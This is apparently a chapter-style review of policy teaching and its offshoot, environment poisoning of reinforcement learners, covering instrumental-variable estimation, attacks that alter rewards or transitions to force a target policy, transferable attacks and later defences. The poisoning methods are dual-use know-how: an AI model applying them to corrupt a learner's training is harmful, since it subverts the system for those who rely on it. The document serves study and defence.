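Sometimes the principal can't experiment and has only records of earlier offers. Suppose a school wants to know how much a homework club improves test scores. Keen pupils always attend and score 14. The others score 12 if they attend and 10 if they don't, so the club adds 2 points for them, but the school can't see who is keen.

On a randomly chosen half of the days, the school offers a snack, which brings everyone to the club. If half the pupils are keen, those who attend score 13.3 on average and those who stay away score 10. This 3.3-point difference overstates the club's effect because it also includes the advantage of being keen.

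The school can get the right answer by comparing days with and without a snack. The snack raises attendance from half the pupils to all of them, and the average score from 12 to 13. Since the extra half of the pupils account for the whole 1-point rise in the average, the club adds 2 points to each of their scores. The snack is an instrumental variable because it affects scores only through attendance and is unrelated to which pupils are keen.

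Yu, Yang and Fan (2022), in *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry*, use the same idea in what they call a strategic MDP. At each step, a new agent arrives with a private type, sees the state and the principal's action, and does what is best for itself at that moment. The principal sees the state, its own action, its reward and an observation that the agent can influence, but it doesn't see the agent's type and may not see the agent's action. The type can affect the observation, the reward and the next state, so simple comparisons of past results are as misleading as they were for the school.

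Their algorithm, PLAN, uses the states and the principal's past actions as instruments. It keeps every model that fits the records well enough, rather than a single estimate. It then values each policy under whichever of these models is least favourable to it, and chooses the policy with the highest value. This keeps the principal from choosing a policy that looks good only because the records contain little information about it.

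With K recorded sequences, the loss compared with the best policy shrinks roughly as 1/√K for simple classes of models. The records need to cover only what the best policy would do. Yu and colleagues support the method with proofs and theoretical applications instead of experiments.

The bound gets worse if past offers had little effect on behaviour. The school divided the difference in average scores by the difference in attendance, which was 0.5, and this doubled any error in the score difference. If the snack had raised attendance by only 5 percentage points, the same error would have been multiplied by 20.

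PLAN also requires the principal to know how types are distributed in the group it wants to influence and how these agents would respond, neither of which is in the records. Each agent's type must also be independent of earlier types, states and actions. This may be reasonable for a shop with a constant stream of new customers, but not for parents who make offers to the same child every afternoon, because a child who liked the park yesterday will probably like it today.

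## How policy teaching became the template for environment poisoning

If a school learns its policy from old records, someone who changes the recorded scores beforehand might get it to adopt whatever policy they want. Security researchers call this data poisoning. In environment poisoning, an attacker changes the rewards or transition probabilities that a learning program experiences during training, so that the attacker's target policy becomes the program's best plan. The parents face much the same problem as the attacker, because they want going home to be the child's best plan.

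### Two lines of descent

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) kept the older name but changed its meaning. It cites Zhang and Parkes's 2008 and 2009 work at the head of a list of earlier poisoning attacks that changed only rewards, although Zhang and Parkes had written about parents, teachers and shops. Three of the paper's five authors, Goran Radanovic, Rati Devidze and Adish Singla, had written a paper with David Parkes in 2019 on learning to collaborate in MDPs.

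Much of the method came from machine teaching, the study of how a teacher who knows what a learner should learn can choose the best training data for it. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that poisoning is the same problem with a hostile teacher. Xiaojin Zhu, one of Rakhsha's co-authors, had worked on machine teaching and co-written *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019). The learner in that paper estimates rewards and transition probabilities from a fixed set of records and then plans using those estimates. The attacker makes the smallest changes to the recorded rewards that will cause the learner to adopt the target policy.

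Ma and colleagues describe their work as a first step in poisoning reinforcement learners. Their review of related work covers reward shaping and the teaching of inverse reinforcement learners but not policy teaching, so they seem to have reached nearly the same optimization problem as Zhang and Parkes by studying data poisoning. Rakhsha and colleagues then extended Ma and colleagues' proof of the minimum cost of an attack. The name "policy teaching" and the original problem therefore came from Zhang and Parkes, and part of the mathematics from Ma and colleagues.

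The second line of influence runs through Zinovi Rabinovich, who led the 2010 work on behaviour cultivation and co-wrote *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Xu and colleagues say that behaviour cultivation inspired their attack, and they reuse its hilly grid and its measure of cost, the KL rate. They cite Zhang and Parkes only once, as an example of changing rewards, an approach they consider impractical when the reward arises inside the agent, for example from a robot's built-in sensors.

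Xu and colleagues also distinguish environment shaping, which helps an agent find its own best policy sooner, from environment poisoning, which imposes someone else's policy. They reclassify behaviour cultivation, the teaching method of their co-author Rabinovich, as poisoning. Rakhsha and colleagues had presented changes to the dynamics as a key novelty of their attacks, and their review of earlier work does not mention the 2010 paper.

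Two later security papers, *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024), cite the founding papers by Zhang and Parkes and by Rakhsha and colleagues.

### The optimizations compared

In a longer paper, which a journal published in 2021, the same five authors let the attacker change rewards and transitions together and covered agents that discount the future. That paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, gives the version of their problem in this table:

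| | Zhang and Parkes | Ma and colleagues | Rakhsha and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | a given policy, or the most valuable one within budget | a given policy | a given policy | given actions in some states |
| Margin | ε in Q values | ε in Q values | ε in the policy's overall score | none |
| Decision variables | non-negative payments | recorded rewards, up or down | rewards, transitions or both | transitions |
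| Cost | expected discounted payments | size of the changes | size of the changes | KL rate from the attacker's ideal process |
| Knowledge of the agent | that it plans optimally; its reward may be unknown | its data and learning method | its original MDP, but not its learning method | from full knowledge to observed behaviour only |

The parents can only add rewards, so they have to promise 1 + 2ε at Home to bring the child home from both School and Park. An attacker who can also lower rewards can take 0.5 + ε away from Park and add 0.5 + ε to Home. With ε = 0.1, the attacker changes each of these two rewards by 0.6, while the parents add 1.2 at Home.

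Part of this difference comes from how each side measures its changes. The attacker's 0.5 + ε is the size of the largest single change, called the ℓ∞ norm, which is a common measure for attacks made before the agent plans. Adding up the sizes of the attacker's changes gives the ℓ1 norm, 1 + 2ε, which equals the parents' total. The parents actually give up treats of that value, while the attacker need not give up anything, because the norm measures how noticeable the changes are.

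The two measures also differ on unvisited states. If the parents could fine the child for time at the park, a fine that kept the child away would add nothing to their expected spending. An attacker who lowered the park's reward by the same amount would still have to count the whole change.

An attacker who can change the reward for each action separately needs even smaller changes. Ma and colleagues prove that the largest change needed lies between

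½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ

Δ is ε plus the largest amount by which another action's Q value exceeds the target action's in any state before the attack. For the child, Δ is 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the bounds on the cost are 0.275 and 0.825, and the true minimum is 0.3. The attacker can use these bounds to estimate the cost before solving the full problem.

The margin of Rakhsha and colleagues applies to a policy's score, which is its average reward per step or, for an agent that discounts, its scaled discounted reward. If the agent departs from the target π by taking action a whenever it is in state s, its score falls by

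μ(s) × [V^π(s) − Q^π(s, a)]

where μ(s) is the share of time that the agent then spends in s, with later visits discounted if the agent discounts rewards. In a state that takes up 1 per cent of the agent's time, the target action's Q value therefore has to be ahead by 100ε to produce a margin of ε in the score.

This margin doesn't work for the full target in the child's example. A child who goes straight home never reaches the park, so what it would do there doesn't affect its score. Rakhsha and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every policy eventually visits every state. Their results fit cyclic tasks, such as managing an inventory, better than a walk that ends at home.

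### Checking one change at a time

The target policy has to beat every other policy by ε, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With 20 states and five actions, there are 20 × 4 = 80 neighbours.

The general test for an optimal policy, which compares one action at a time, already shows that a target that beats all its neighbours is optimal. The proof must still show that no policy differing from the target in several states comes within ε of it. If the only actions available in each state are the target's and those of such a rival, the target is still the best policy available. So in at least one state where the two differ, switching to the target's action raises the rival's score.

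The improved rival differs from the target in one fewer state. Repeating this step eventually produces a policy that differs from the target in only one state and scores at least as well as the original rival. That policy is a neighbour of the target, so it scores at least ε below the target, and so does the original rival.

As in policy teaching, the constraints are linear if the attacker changes only rewards. Changing the transitions makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a suboptimal solution. On a chain of 100 states, Rakhsha and colleagues needed 0.6 seconds to find the best reward changes, about two minutes to find an approximate solution that changed only the transitions, and four and a half minutes to find one that changed both rewards and transitions.

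### Which targets an attacker can reach

An attacker who can change the reward of every action can induce any policy if the agent has finitely many states and actions, just as a principal who pays for actions can. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two states and the actions "stay" and "move". Staying earns 1, moving earns nothing, and the attacker wants the agent to move every time. They use a margin of 1 and measure the size of an attack by the square root of the sum of squared reward changes, so the smallest attack swaps the two rewards.

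This guarantee doesn't extend to every learner. Ma and colleagues also study the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with continuous states. Its best control is always a linear function of the state, so an attacker who changes its rewards can't make it learn a nonlinear policy. The attacker can induce a linear policy only if that policy would be optimal for some loss function of the form the controller assumes.

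Changing the transitions can fail even in small problems, for example when all rewards are equal. Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for success. Roughly, wherever the target action doesn't already beat the alternatives by the required margin, the future it leads to must be good enough to make up for any immediate disadvantage and still leave that margin. The attacker can then make the alternatives lead somewhere worse.

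In Rakhsha and colleagues' first experiments, on a chain of four states, attacks on the transitions were impossible when the required margin was above 0.85. Attacks on the rewards were still possible but required larger changes. In the longer paper, attacking both together could require much less total change than attacking either alone.

### Attacks during learning

A program that is still learning has no settled policy, so Rakhsha and colleagues measure how often it departs from the target policy and how much the attacker changes the program's experience per step. They assume that the program makes only a limited number of mistakes in any environment. If the target is the best policy in the altered environment, such a program will soon depart from it only rarely.

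The attacker can then keep the cost low by leaving the rewards and transitions of the target actions unchanged. In the child's case, the attacker only has to lower the reward for going from School to the park and the reward for staying at the park, each by 0.5 + ε. Once the child always goes straight home, neither change has any effect and the attacker's cost stops growing, just as the commuter who switched to the bus no longer pays the toll. The parents, however, have to keep paying for as long as they want the child home.

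Steering a better learner therefore has a lower attack cost, because the learner spends less time on the actions that the attacker has spoiled. In experiments with four and nine states, how often the learner departed from the target actions and the average attack cost both kept falling for a learner whose average regret was guaranteed to vanish, but levelled off for a Q-learner that explored at a constant rate. When the attack also changed the target actions, the total attack cost grew in proportion to time. Rakhsha and colleagues note that their experiments don't show which learning algorithms are most vulnerable.

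Xu and colleagues use an attacker that is itself a reinforcement learner. It observes the victim's policy at intervals and changes the heights of squares on the hilly grid, which changes how likely each move is to succeed. By the end of training, the victim took the desired action in 95 per cent of the chosen states. Two versions of an earlier attack that altered rewards reached 85 and 40 per cent.

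An attack strategy trained against one learning algorithm also worked against others, succeeding in more than 80 per cent of the chosen states within 3,000 steps for every combination of three algorithms. Xu and colleagues explain that the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm affects only how efficiently the learner finds it. For the same reason, Zhang and Parkes need an agent that can find its best plan but don't need to know how. In a harder test, where the attacker had to infer the victim's policy from its movements, the attacker eventually did as well but took longer.

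Xu and colleagues describe their test environments as quite simplistic, and their attacker already knew how its changes would affect the dynamics. Some changes were also large. In one grid, the attacker raised by 0.793 the probability that a certain action would leave the victim where it was. Such a change adds little to the KL rate if the victim seldom takes the action, but anyone who inspected the environment would probably notice it. In a doctoral summary also called *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu argues that the danger is real because outsiders can often access a training environment's settings.

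Rabinovich and others continued this work. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, studied attackers who know neither the environment nor the learner. Bector, Aradhya and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks*, looked for better ways to spread the attacker's effort over time, again on a three-dimensional grid. Researchers also studied new ways to poison fixed records, the setting Ma and colleagues had started with. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied attacks that reduce how well the recorded sequences cover what a policy needs.

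### What makes policy teaching benign

Ma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both state that teaching and attacking are mathematically equivalent. This is true of the central constraints, since the same rewards make going home the child's best plan whether a parent or a kidnapper wants the child there. But the equivalence doesn't extend to the founding problem's ban on negative payments. That ban is also a mathematical constraint, and it guarantees that a child who plans well and knows its own preferences ends up no worse off than before.

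The interventions differ in how much the child gets from the afternoon. Without any intervention, the child gets 2. With the parents' treats, the child goes home and gets 2 + 2ε. If an attacker makes the park less enjoyable and home more enjoyable, by 0.5 + ε each, the child goes home and gets 1.5 + ε. If the attacker only falsifies the rewards, the child goes home expecting 1.5 + ε but gets 1.

Falsifying a child's rewards makes little sense, because the child can tell whether it is having fun. A program's only information about reward is the number it receives, so an attacker can overwrite that number without providing anything of value. The loss falls on whoever wanted the program to do its original job, so the attacker, unlike the parents, can leave most of the burden of intervening to others.

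Secrecy is a less reliable sign of an attack. Whether it faces a teacher or an attacker, the learner has to notice the changed rewards, or they won't affect its plan. An attacker hides the fact that someone changed them. But the learner in behaviour cultivation didn't know about its teacher either, and Rabinovich and colleagues still compared the method to training wheels. Similarly, parents who secretly asked the park keeper to send their child away might mean well, but the child would have no chance to object.

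The founding version doesn't include the agent's interests in the objective either. The agent's only protection is that it can refuse a payment and carry on as before, and other people have no protection. If a burglar openly offered a guard a generous sum to leave a door unlocked, the offer would satisfy every condition that Zhang and Parkes impose, even though it would benefit the guard at the expense of the building's owner.

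"Benign" therefore describes more than the principal's intention, but mathematical conditions can guarantee only part of what it means. An admissibility condition can protect the agent from loss, and a designer can add another to protect third parties if the model includes them. But no condition on the size of the payments can show that the reported rewards are true or that the target policy is good. In the experiments on steering human choices, one method likewise produced both an exploitative trustee and a fair one.

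### From attack back to teaching

Some of the researchers who had developed the attacks later used the same mathematics for protection. Kiarash Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic worked on defences against reward poisoning in 2021. With Jiarui Gan, they then wrote *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, which they describe as a dual to the problem of reward poisoning. An attacker forces the agent to adopt one particular policy, whereas their designer only wants the agent to avoid certain actions and perform well under the original reward.

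The designer chooses a new reward function R to minimize

‖R̄ − R‖₂ − λρ

where R̄ is the original reward, ρ is the agent's score under R̄, and λ sets how much performance matters. The first term is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The designer assumes the worst about which nearly optimal policy the agent will choose, and every such policy must avoid the forbidden actions in the states it visits.

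Suppose the parents object only to the child staying at the park for a second step. They could bring the child straight home, but the child would then lose 1 by its own reward. If they let it stop at the park once and then go home, it would lose only 0.5. The second plan takes a smaller change and is better for the child, so the parents should choose it.

Finding the best plan in general is much harder than forcing a given policy, because the designer has to choose which of the many permitted policies to induce. This choice makes it NP-hard to find even an approximate solution, whether or not the designer considers performance. The difficulty disappears if actions don't affect later states, because the designer can then treat each state separately.

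Banihashem and colleagues therefore propose a local search. It starts with the best-performing permitted policy and looks for a single state where forbidding the current action improves the overall result. It repeats this until no such change helps. The search always stops, but it may miss the best solution.

They tested it on three small grids. In one, the agent likes walking on grass that the designer wants to preserve. The best permitted policy takes a detour to the agent's usual goal, but the search sends the agent to a different goal. The agent earns less there, but the designer doesn't have to change the rewards as much, which lowers the combined cost from 9.46 to 7.92.

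In another grid, the agent has to keep away from the edge of a cliff. The search keeps the best permitted policy, which takes a longer path to the goal. A method that looks only for an easy-to-induce policy makes the agent walk back and forth between its starting square and the one below, so the agent stays safe but never reaches the goal.

The designer in the new problem has a protective aim but, like the attacker, is penalized for the size of each reward change, whether or not the agent ever encounters it. The designer may also lower rewards as well as raise them. These rules suit a designer who writes a robot's reward function. But lowering rewards for a person with their own preferences would amount to a fine, which the original version of policy teaching was meant to exclude.
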